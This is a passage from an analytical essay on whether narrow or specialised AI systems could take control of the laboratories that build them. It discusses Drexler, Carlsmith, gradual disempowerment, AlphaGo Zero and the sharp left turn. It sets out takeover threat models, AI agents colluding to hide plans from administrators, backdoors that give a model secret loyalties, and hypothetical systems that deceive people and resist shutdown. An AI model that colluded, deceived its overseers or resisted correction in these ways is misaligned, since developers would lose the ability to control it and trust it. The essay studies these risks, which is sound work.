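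Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States developed to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a real but much smaller example. The worm was sophisticated and destructive, but its strategy came entirely from people, who spent years developing it.

A critic could reply that the person and the system together have everything Carlsmith asks for, so the example changes nothing. This is partly right, but who does the planning affects how the danger can be prevented. Human conspirators leave messages and payments that police know how to investigate, and companies can refuse to serve them. One person can also direct only so many systems at once, a limit that autonomous agents don't have. But the danger could arrive sooner, because systems may become excellent at carrying out tasks well before they become good strategists.

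The scenario is weaker support for the idea that one skill is enough than it first appears. Its system excels at hacking, manipulation and strategic analysis, so it is a broad system that lacks agency. The scenario also describes misuse throughout.

Damage requires even less than this. If a single program managed a country's electricity grid, one bug could cause a disaster. Ordinary regulation may not prevent this, though some people expect it to because the danger is so obvious. After the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, regulators introduced new rules, but these failed to protect investors in another flash crash in August 2015. The trading programs did not gain control of anything in either crash.

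### What the system itself would need

In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith adds conditions for a rational takeover attempt. Besides planning well and understanding power, the system would need motives that concern outcomes in the world and a time horizon long enough to complete the takeover and benefit from it. Its incentives would also have to favour the attempt over the alternatives.

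An assistant that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from taking over the world if that would take longer. A hacking agent trained only on one-hour exercises would be in a similar position. It might plan well and pursue the outcome of getting into the target machine, but power over a laboratory next month would not improve its score on the current exercise.

Having only one skill could be a handicap even for a system that met all these conditions. The essay points out that a system with many routes to power can get around an inhibition by choosing another route. A fairly crude aversion to hacking data centres or lying to people might be enough to stop a system that had no other options. Outside defences would presumably be easier too, since a laboratory that knew its system could attack only through the network could concentrate on guarding it.

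The gap is much smaller for jagged general-purpose models, which already have some ability to plan and some knowledge of organisations. Sienicki and Sienicki note that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. The most plausible version of the position therefore involves a model that is, say, superhuman at hacking but only adequate at planning. With access to every computer in the building, it could make quite a few planning mistakes and still succeed. But such a model would have one extreme skill and several modest ones, which makes it very different from a program that can do only one thing.

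### When people could use a narrow system to control its developers

People can use a narrow AI tool to gain control over a laboratory because they supply the other necessary abilities themselves. A state could do this from outside, with the "AI police" deciding what laboratories were allowed to build and superior surveillance helping to enforce those decisions. Plotters could also target the laboratory directly. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* calls it plausible that they would try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever institution controlled access to the most capable AI.

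A faction inside the laboratory would start with an advantage. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of frontier AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup. Advanced AI could help them by providing a workforce loyal only to them, having secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or giving a few people exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

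The report is about AI that is more broadly capable than humans, but a narrow tool might be enough for some of the steps. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions that an engineer or a cyberattack could insert a backdoor, a hidden means of controlling a system. An engineer with a good hacking tool might get past the checks on a laboratory's training code and give its next model a secret loyalty. This would give the engineer, rather than the tool, control over the developers.

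Control could later shift from the people to the system through the dependence described earlier. If the faction's strategy program had never been wrong, nobody would want to risk their job by ignoring its advice. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the system. That right and that option protect people only while they are still able and willing to use them.

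Restricting access to a dangerous tool, as Anthropic did with Mythos, keeps it from outside plotters for a while and gives defenders time to fix their software. But it also leaves a private company to decide who gets the tool and who gets help defending against it, which makes the company a more valuable target. The restriction also doesn't stop a faction among the staff who already have access.

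## The case that many specialised systems could take control together

A program that can only hack cannot do the planning needed to control a laboratory. But the same laboratory may also run a program that plans, and others that write messages, choose training data or manage computers. These programs could be dangerous together even if none is dangerous alone, and assessing each one separately could miss this.

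Drexler (2019) gives the most detailed account of a collection of specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argues that AI could come to perform every task at a superhuman level without anyone building a single all-purpose agent. Drexler offered this as a reassuring alternative to one machine that improves itself and then takes over. Less optimistic writers have pointed out that the specialised systems might together act as an agent anyway, that they might collude, or that people might come to depend on them too heavily to change course.

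### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler calls the collection "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a system performs for somebody, with limits on the result, time and resources. In Drexler's main example, translation, a good system may need to know about sport, chemistry, history and human motives, but it uses this knowledge only to turn one text into another. Drexler thinks a well-bounded task can be enough to make a system safe, however much it knows, whereas Bengio and colleagues would make a narrow agent safe partly by limiting what it knows.

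No fixed set of services could do everything people want, so the collection must include services that build new ones. One system might interpret a client's request while others suggest designs, write and test the software, monitor the product in use and collect feedback for the next version. By Drexler's definition, the whole collection can do anything that an artificial general intelligence could. Similarly, the residents of a city can together perform heart surgery and mend roofs, although hardly any of them can do both.

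The collection of systems could also get better at AI research. Drexler reasons that if AI gradually automates all human tasks, it will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do. Separate systems would look for better training methods, network designs and chips, and developers would use the results in the next generation of services. No program would have to rewrite itself, and a translation system, for example, would not need to contain the systems that developed it.

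### Why Drexler expects people to stay in charge

Drexler first argues that the systems' tasks are limited. A translation system, like the coffee-fetching assistant described earlier, finishes too soon to benefit from acquiring money or preventing its own replacement. Pursuing such goals would slow its translation, so training for quality and efficiency should discourage them.

Dividing the work also gives developers many places to intervene. They can decide what information each component receives, whether it keeps memory between jobs and how much computing power it gets. They can test a component separately before using it in a larger system, and have other systems look for faults in its proposals. A single agent that modified itself would give them fewer of these opportunities, and might have reasons to deceive its testers.

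Competition could still push people into handing over decisions to AI systems. Drexler accepts this for tactical decisions, such as those on a battlefield or in a financial market, where a fast reaction can be worth a considerable risk. But strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually leave time to think. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest excellent options, so senior people would lose little by making the final choice themselves. Drexler expects them to insist on it.

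This reasoning fits a government or a hospital better than an AI laboratory. Drexler thinks basic research on algorithms could be fast and safe with relatively little human guidance, because people can take care later, when they develop applications. But basic research is a large part of what an AI laboratory does, and it helps determine what the laboratory can build next. Drexler would therefore give the least supervision to the work that matters most for control over developers.

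In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler warns that interactions among the services might produce agent-like behaviour, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He wrote most of it between 2016 and 2018, before general-purpose language models became the leading systems. A company that wants ten specialised services today can give one model ten sets of instructions. The services still divide the labour, but they have the same training and probably many of the same faults.

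### When the parts add up to an agent

Carlsmith sees safety benefits in specialisation. A system that is very good at one kind of medical research but can't hack, persuade or plan a military campaign seems much less dangerous than a generalist, and about as useful for curing cancer. But many jobs need several skills, so someone or something has to coordinate the specialists. Carlsmith warns that a well-coordinated set "can end up acting as a quite general and agentic system". On this account, the set can make and carry out plans even if none of its parts does any planning.

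Bengio and colleagues describe how even the goal-free system they consider safest could become part of an agent. The system would answer questions by estimating probabilities. A user could ask it what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, and have a second program carry out the answer. The user could then feed the results back as new information and repeat the question. Together the two programs would pursue a goal over many steps, even though the first only estimates probabilities and the second only follows instructions.

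In this example the goal comes from the user, so the assembled system is an agent but does not yet oppose the people who assembled it. To oppose them, it would need a lasting objective that conflicted with theirs and enough access to act on it. Drexler doubts that a collection of services would acquire such an objective by itself, though it might appear to have one, because useful services stay in operation, attract more computing power and are protected against tampering. Drexler calls these tendencies "tropisms", the word for a plant's growth towards light, and compares them to the global economy, which accumulates resources without having a will. The claim that the collection would turn itself into an agent in order to survive is circular, because only an agent would act in order to survive.

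Drexler is right about the circularity, but developers may build the missing agent themselves, because coordinating specialists is tedious. As Carlsmith notes, people would rather have one personal assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel, and companies will feel pressure to automate the pursuit of long-term objectives as well as the individual steps. A system that coordinated a laboratory's specialists for months at a time would need broad knowledge of the laboratory and its staff, so it would almost certainly be a general-purpose model that used the narrow systems as tools. The danger would then come mainly from the coordinator, and keeping the other systems narrow would do little to reduce it.

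### What collusion would require

Specialised systems might also cooperate against their developers without a coordinator. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is rational for two AI systems to work together at people's expense if this makes their goals easier to achieve, even if nobody programmed them to cooperate. The researchers therefore worry about narrow agents with complementary skills, at least if the agents tend to preserve themselves. For instance, a hacking agent might give a persuasive agent access to private messages, and the persuasive agent might talk an administrator out of investigating.

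This would require quite a lot of each system:

- It would need a goal that extended beyond its current task and that the joint action would serve.
- It would have to know that the other system existed, and have some idea of what that system could do and would gain.
- It would need a way to coordinate, either by exchanging messages or by correctly predicting what the other would do.
- It would have to expect the other to play its part and not expose the plan.

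A Go program and a protein predictor meet none of these conditions, even if they run on the same network. The argument applies to agents that have some information about their surroundings, which most single-task systems lack.

Drexler thinks collusion would be fragile even among capable agents. It is hardest when there are many participants with different histories and objectives, when each acts only once and mostly out of sight of the others, and when a single defector could ruin the plan. Drexler argues that developers have ordinary engineering reasons to prefer these conditions, because they will get better answers if several systems propose solutions and a varied group of critics looks for mistakes.

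Variety among the critics matters a great deal. Suppose each of five critics has a 50% chance of noticing a deceptive answer. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time, since 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five could miss it half the time, in which case the extra four would add no protection.

A common worry is that superintelligent systems could work out how to cooperate without exchanging messages, because each could infer that others like it existed. Drexler replies that such systems would also infer that critics unlike themselves existed, and would realise that deception was risky. This is a reasonable answer if the laboratory uses varied critics.

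But Drexler's argument is about systems that answer questions, and a laboratory's agents may work in very different conditions. A few of them might edit the same software for months and read one another's changes. If the laboratory built them all from one model, they would also have similar histories and possibly similar goals, a case that Bengio and colleagues consider particularly important. This would be the cheapest arrangement for the laboratory, and it would have several of the features that make collusion easier. Using many agents may do little to prevent collusion, since hundreds of general-purpose agents took part in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

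### Dependence without a plot

People could also lose control to systems that never cooperate and have no goals beyond their tasks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most influential account of this passive loss of control, described earlier. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because all three need people to do the work. A government that depends on its citizens as soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, for example, can't neglect them completely.

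If AI systems did most of the work, people would no longer be needed, and they would find it harder to steer what happens deliberately. Politicians might still pass the laws, for example, while AI systems advised them on what to pass, drafted the text and explained what existing law meant. Each transfer of work to AI could be an improvement by itself, and anyone who refused it would fall behind competitors who accepted it. Human influence could therefore shrink even if no AI system was trying to reduce it.

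Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, but their argument extends fairly naturally to a single company. A laboratory also depends on its directors to give instructions and on its staff to notice when an instruction is foolish, argue about it or refuse to carry it out. Replacing the staff with software removes their check on the directors, which nobody designed and which doesn't appear on any list of safeguards.

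The pressure to delegate can start well before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams that combine humans and AI assistants. Inside a laboratory, a research group that let its AI assistants make more decisions might publish sooner and receive a bigger budget. Other groups would then have a reason to copy it, even if its members no longer fully understood their own results.

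### Four systems in one laboratory

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory gives four jobs to four separately trained systems, one each year. None has an aim beyond its job, and they can communicate with each other only through their ordinary work.

| Job the laboratory hands over | What people still decide | What people stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| **Data selection:** choosing the text that will train the next model | Which sources to allow, and how large the model will be | Reading more than a tiny sample of the data |
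| **Code review:** approving changes to the training and monitoring software | The rules for approval, and whether to overrule a particular verdict | Reading most of the code |
| **Evaluation:** testing finished models and reporting on them | The pass mark, and whether to release the model | Forming their own opinion of each model |
| **Compute scheduling:** dividing the processors among jobs | The total budget and the general priorities | Choosing which experiments to run |

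After the first year, the laboratory has given up very little. If the data selector misbehaves, the staff can go back to their old filters the next day and accept a slightly worse model. After the second year, fewer engineers know the code well, but people still test every finished model, so they have a good chance of noticing problems with the data or the code.

Handing over evaluation removes that protection. The evaluator's report is now the main evidence that the data selector and the code reviewer are working properly, and hardly anyone checks the evaluator. An engineer who wanted to check it would need processors to run separate tests, and in the fourth year that request goes to the scheduler. If the scheduler ranks jobs by how much they are likely to raise the next model's score, the engineer's audit will be at the bottom of the queue every week.

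Now suppose that the evaluator gives slightly too much credit to answers that sound confident. The data selector, which the laboratory trained to raise scores, picks more text by confident writers. The code reviewer, which learned from earlier changes that led to high scores, approves changes with the same effect. The scheduler gives more processors to whichever training runs score best. After several generations the laboratory is building smooth, overconfident models that nobody there would have asked for, although three of the four systems are doing what their developers intended.

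The directors still choose the budget, the pass mark and the release date. By Drexler's standard, they have kept the strategic decisions and delegated only tactical ones. But almost everything they know about their models comes from the four systems, so making these decisions gives them less power than Drexler's argument suggests.

Whether the directors have lost control depends on what happens when somebody discovers the flaw. If an engineer reruns the old tests on a borrowed computer and the directors replace the evaluator within a month, the laboratory has only had an embarrassing fault. If replacing it would take a year and make the laboratory lose its lead, the directors might decide to keep using the flawed evaluator, which could be a terrible decision but would still be their own.

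The developers would have lost control if they ordered the change and could not carry it out. This could happen if nobody left at the laboratory could build an evaluator without help from the other systems, every test relied on the old evaluator's judgements, and switching everything off would leave the developers unable to start again. Sienicki and Sienicki apply a similar test to civilisation as a whole, counting a loss of influence as permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore it.

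In this extreme case, the four systems together would meet most of the definition of control over developers. It would still be odd to say that the scheduler or the evaluator had taken control. No system would be exercising control on purpose, and removing any one of them might not return it to the directors.

### Would the people in charge let it happen?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. If the few dozen leaders of the main states and AI companies had aligned AI systems, they could ask for a truthful warning when they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reason to act on it. The essay accepts that all humans might lose power even if developers had solved technical alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme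 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve their interests better than they would. A gradual problem should also be easier to study and correct than a sudden takeover, especially with powerful AI to help.

The four-system laboratory does rely on misalignment, though it is very mild. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that mild misalignment would last. AI systems working on alignment would probably either be aligned enough to fix the remaining faults or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would be a more familiar kind of takeover. The essay allows for a middle case, in which systems neither help with alignment nor obstruct it. The laboratory's narrow systems fit this case because none of them works on alignment.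 If the laboratory also had a good general-purpose model, its staff could ask that model to look for flaws in the evaluator, but they would have to think of doing so.

Defenders of the gradual argument also doubt that formal power guarantees real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name. Centuries ago the king had a great deal of say over how much was collected and could spend the proceeds, but now he has almost no control over either. Similarly, a laboratory's AI systems might end up serving the laboratory as an institution, while its directors approved whatever the systems recommended.

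However, the British monarchy is a poor example of rulers losing power without noticing. Charles I tried to rule against the wishes of Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later kings knew this and gave up their remaining powers peacefully. If AI systems gained power in this way, there would be open conflict first, and people would have a chance to win it.

Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised opposition. People usually object when their society is sliding towards disaster. In the invented laboratory, engineers whose audits never ran would complain, and one of them might go to a journalist or a regulator.

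Resistance of this kind works best against changes that people can see. Engineers will notice if they lose their processors, but they may not notice that the evaluator gives confident answers higher scores. The laboratory could improve its chances by keeping a few people who still review code by hand, storing old versions of its tests and data filters, and switching off each system for a week every year to see whether the staff can manage without it. Stored versions give a laboratory an advantage over a society, which can't restore an earlier version of its economy. But if automated research made each generation of models much quicker to build, a flaw could pass through several generations between yearly shutdowns.

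## The case that narrow systems do not stay narrow

The four systems in the invented laboratory stick to their jobs for years. Supporters of the last of the four positions doubt that real systems will. If they are right, it may be true that a Go program could never take over a laboratory, but that is little reassurance, because the laboratory will soon be running a broader system.

A narrow system might gain abilities outside its task, or its developers might replace it with a more general one. Developers have often replaced narrow systems this way, but it is hard to find a single-task program that became general by itself.

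### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 online games it played against leading professionals in January 2017. In May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, whom Scientific American described as the world's top player. All these versions had learned partly from human games.

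AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned from none. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it began with random weights and the rules of the game, and improved by repeating a loop:

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each possible move, along with an estimate v of who will win.
2. A search program uses these outputs to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π.
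3. The program plays both sides of a game using π, and records the result z as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the quantity that the algorithm reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network rates moves the same way the search does. The search looks ahead, so it nearly always finds better moves than the network's first guess. This gives the network a slightly stronger player to imitate, and the search improves as the network does.

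After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for about 40 days, on 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. The imitating network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

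*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero needed four hours of training to overtake the chess engine Stockfish, under two to overtake the shogi engine Elmo, and eight to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. These times are a little misleading because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. Four hours of chess therefore took 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

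*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program could be both general and strong. This is true of the method, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each of three games. Each network was about as narrow as Deep Blue, and the one that beat Stockfish at chess could not play shogi.

The difference was that the second and third systems took so little work. Earlier chess engines relied on features that experts had designed and tuned over decades, whereas DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, except that it adjusted the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves. A laboratory with a method like this can produce a new specialist system very quickly. But getting better at a task does not by itself make a system broader. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games and became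 far better than any human, but it learned nothing except Go.

### What the leap was evidence for

AlphaGo Zero revived a late-2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they called "foom". Their blog posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

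Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can produce almost anything more cheaply than anyone else, and then to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

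The nearest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and it broke up without displacing anybody. Hanson argued that a few brilliant ideas are seldom enough to make a tool effective, because it also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

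Yudkowsky thought the human brain was a better precedent than Engelbart's team, because the brain did let one species take over. He thought the outcome depended on how quickly the results of one improvement could feed into the next, and Engelbart's team had to do most of its improving with ordinary human brains.

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the 2017 result as evidence against Hanson. DeepMind had discarded the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries and built a better player without it. A single laboratory had done this with a fairly simple design, without relying on a whole economy of companies to supply specialised parts. Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to being far better than them in about two years, although no program had redesigned itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that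 Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he argued that if progress was this fast without whatever makes humans general, it was strange to expect slow progress once AI had it.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy, and that nobody had doubted rapid progress on single tasks. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple tool with superhuman abilities, which computer science already had in programs that sort lists. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and managing the complications is most of the work. He therefore argued that finding another good tool does not show that a handful of them would be enough for such a broad range of tasks.

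Hanson has the stronger argument about what Go can prove about general ability. Ngo, who has also debated against Yudkowsky, likewise starts from the observation that very ungeneral systems have solved several "grand challenges" of AI. But AlphaGo Zero was some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because DeepMind had improved the program by removing complications. For example, merging two separate networks into one raised its Elo rating by about 600 points, enough to win roughly 97% of games against the unmerged version. One person who followed the exchange suggested that long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be more informative.

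Another reason the leap might not carry over to the abilities that control would require is that software cannot check success at them. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determined who had won. *Sharp left turn discourse*, an essay from early 2025, points out that the same method works in mathematics, where proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct. No software can do this for military strategy, law or running a business. The essay noted that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. By 2026 AI systems were settling century-old conjectures, as one would expect if the fastest gains come where a computer can check the answers.

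Like Go, hacking gives clearer feedback than most of the other tasks a takeover would involve. Nobody can run millions of trials of keeping a laboratory's staff obedient for a year. A sudden leap in one dangerous skill, such as hacking, is therefore easier to imagine than a sudden leap in everything from concealment to long-term planning.

Yudkowsky later made a more modest point in *AGI Ruin*, that nobody should count on a system pausing when it reaches human level. His example was AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of practice. The point applies even to a system that never learns a second skill.

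### Red cars and blue cars

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes an essay, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, which argues that developers often cannot give an AI system a useful skill without also giving it a dangerous one. If they train a system to drive red cars very well, they should not be surprised when it can also drive blue cars, and any safety plan that depends on its being unable to do so is foolish.

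The comparison is a response to a proposal that senior people in AI made in conversation. A company would build an extremely persuasive system and use it to convince politicians everywhere to ban dangerous AI development. The system would supposedly be safe because it would only talk, and would have no robots or biology laboratory.

The supplement objects that this kind of persuasion would require very broad abilities. After one world leader met the system and came out with completely different opinions, the others would refuse to meet it. A system that could succeed anyway would have to predict how wary, intelligent people would react to many possible approaches and find one of the few that worked, so it would need to be able to think at least every thought they could. Because developers train such a system rather than design its parts, they cannot limit these abilities to predicting politicians.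 If ordinary arguments were enough to persuade the politicians, people could present those arguments themselves.

A system that only proves mathematical theorems looks more promising, because a simple program can check its proofs and people hardly need to look at them. But nobody has found a theorem whose proof would prevent someone else from building a dangerous AI. According to the supplement, this is probably typical, and tasks narrow enough to be safe are probably seldom important enough to change the world.

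The comparison is weak because a car's colour makes no difference to driving it, so driving a red car and driving a blue car are the same task. Chess and shogi are much more alike than bridge design and blackmail, yet AlphaZero's chess network could not play shogi. The comparison fails when two tasks need different knowledge, or when a system built for one cannot receive the information or take the actions that the other involves.

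The driving example also provides no evidence about motives, since a person who can drive a blue car will not necessarily steal one. The supplement has a separate argument that a sufficiently capable system would notice that its own goals, whatever they were, would be easier to achieve outside its operators' control. But that argument is about goals and awareness, and a driver's skill with cars of different colours doesn't support it.

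Yudkowsky has allowed for an exception too. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a group chat from September 2021, he said that in principle an AI could be superhuman at designing proteins and microscopic machines but worse than a human at psychological manipulation, because its developers had asked it not to think much about that subject. It would also have to accept limits on improving itself. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about building such a system safely, but if one is possible at all, an AI could be highly skilled in even a powerful technology without being as skilled at handling people.

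The disagreement is partly about what general ability consists of. Humans never evolved separate abilities for physics, chemistry and computer science, so all three presumably depend on something we evolved for other reasons. People who emphasise this expect an AI that could match human chemists to match human engineers at about the same time. On another view, general ability is like a toolbox. People can combine a saw, a hammer and a screwdriver to build wardrobes and most other furniture, even though the toolbox has no tool specifically for building wardrobes.

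If an AI system's skills are separate, like tools in a toolbox, a laboratory could leave some out. This would be easy if the dangerous task needed an unusual skill and hard if it needed only common ones. Persuading a suspicious politician and deceiving a laboratory's security staff both require a good model of what other people know and want, so it would be difficult to train a system for one without helping it with the other. The persuasion tools described earlier, which would appeal to the emotions of voters who were off their guard, might need a much less detailed model. Measurements and experiments would have to show how far skills rise together and how far training in one changes another.

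### Why developers build general systems

Even if narrow systems could do a great deal safely, companies might not want them. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives three reasons to expect developers to build systems that can plan and understand their situation:

- Such systems are useful, because many valuable tasks involve pursuing a goal in a complicated world.
- The available techniques may favour them, since training a model broadly and then adapting it can be an efficient way to get it to do a particular job.
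- They may appear as a by-product of sophistication. A system that receives one kind of information might infer something strategically important that its developers never expected it to work out.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness, and would be substantially reassured if systems without these abilities proved just as good at the work people want done.

The recent history of language software is discouraging for anyone who hopes companies will keep using narrow systems. A company that wanted to translate documents, summarise them and sort customers' complaints used to need a separate system for each job. One general-purpose model can now do all three and also reply to the complaints. Companies replaced many of their specialised programs, rather than extending them, once a general one was good enough and easier to set up.

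The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar point about money. It says that Deep Blue's win over Kasparov had little effect on the economy, and that people did not expect a large one until ChatGPT. The comparison is fair for those two systems, but it understates the value of narrow systems. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation, yet it has changed how biologists work.

There is a reasonable case that specialised systems will outcompete general ones. Software can now do much of the tuning that used to make each new system expensive, so it may be quicker to train a small model for one job than to wait for a large one to learn it. A smaller system is usually cheaper to run. It is also easier to verify, because someone testing a program that reads X-rays can concentrate on X-rays, whereas a general-purpose model could do almost anything with almost any input. Officials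 who have spent decades gaining power will also not want to hand it to a machine that nobody can test, and they can get the factory automation and surveillance they want from narrower software.

Freezing a general-purpose model's weights does not reliably limit what it can do, because notes and tools can make long plans possible. This counts against the claim that a system with fixed weights, even one that can store notes, can only choose among things it already knows how to do until somebody trains it again. Even where that claim holds, it offers limited reassurance, because developers retrain their systems all the time and next year's model may not have the limits of this year's.

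People who plan around a weakness in AI systems tend to forget that it may not last. In 2021 AI systems could write only short pieces of code and could not reliably do arithmetic. Five years later they were writing programs by themselves and doing original mathematics. In 2023 some people specialized in phrasing requests to language models, but within a couple of years the models understood ordinary requests well enough that the skill was of little use. Given this record, it would be strange to assume that models will stay bad at the same things. But it is hard to predict which abilities will come next, so the record does not show that models will soon be good at taking over laboratories.

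Specialised systems are still cheaper and easier to verify where the task is stable, the data are clean and mistakes are easy to score, as in chess or protein prediction. General-purpose models have the advantage where a job involves language, people or constant changes of plan, as most work at an AI laboratory does. A laboratory can also keep both, with a general-purpose model coordinating the specialised systems.

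### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022), Soares argued that these changes would not happen gradually enough for developers to test each new ability, or at least that the tests would stop being informative at the worst moment. He used the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which a system begins to work very well in domains far outside its training, including ones that would let it reshape the world. In this scenario, the system's good behaviour does not generalise along with its abilities, so methods that had kept it under control stop working.

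Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in many video games and simulations. The company teaches it to let certain characters remove it from a game, not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*, and to give sensible answers to moral dilemmas. This goes well, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities improve quickly. Its ability to judge situations accurately carries over to new settings, but its willingness to be shut down does not, and it begins to deceive people when this is useful.

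Soares argues that accurate reasoning would generalise and the developers' goals would not, because accurate reasoning helps with almost every task, so very different kinds of training all push a system towards it. Nothing pushes as hard towards the developers' goals, because a system can reason well in pursuit of practically anything. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but when those descendants became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms rather than adopting it as their aim.

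The prediction does not depend on a system rewriting itself, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains. According to *Sharp Left Turn*, a later defence, the prediction also describes particular dynamics that would cause alignment to break, which goes beyond observing that abilities have spread further than alignment. These dynamics are hard to test in advance. Soares admits that most of the early evidence is already available and that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient.

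The most thorough criticism is by Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Pope accepts that human abilities shot up, but blames a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, and almost everything it has learned disappears when it dies. Suppose, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years. That is

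2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

while evolution makes only one small change to the genes. When humans began to pass knowledge on through culture, they could keep some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They already spend most of their computing power on training a few large models, and do not train billions of small ones and then delete what each has learned. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect a similar leap, though AI systems could still improve very quickly by doing AI research or collecting their own data. He expects those routes to be less abrupt and to give developers more opportunity to experiment.

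*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope sets too high a standard. If people had to ignore every precedent whose mechanism they understood and could not apply directly to AI, they would have to give up nearly all arguments from precedent. This is a fair objection to Pope's broadest conclusion, but it does not address the calculation. Anyone who uses human evolution to predict the size of a leap in AI still has to explain what would cause a hundred-thousandfold speed-up.

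*Sharp left turn discourse* suggests that passing knowledge on is only one part of human progress. People also judge which ideas make sense, discard the rest, and build on what remains. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data or bigger brains. The essay argued that the AI models available at the time could not do much of this, because a model that noticed its own mistake would forget the correction when the conversation ended. On this view, the sharp left turn will come when AI systems can keep learning by themselves in any field. That could take a couple of years, and the essay predicts that developers will waste the time.

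One reader replied that even an ordinary improvement takes an enormous amount of computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the computing power needed for pre-training rises with the twentieth power of the accuracy required, so doubling the accuracy would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. If each model is only slightly better than the last, methods that control one will probably work on the next. But the estimate applies only if the training method stays the same, and the essay's concern is that somebody will find a better one.

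Pope's argument considerably weakens the evolutionary analogy, which was the main evidence for a sudden turn. It does less to weaken the idea that good behaviour might fail to keep up with new abilities, which could also happen slowly. Both the sudden and the slow version concern systems that can already act in many domains. AlphaGo Zero, which only played Go, became superhuman at it in three days and never had occasion to resist being switched off.

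### Generality without self-improvement

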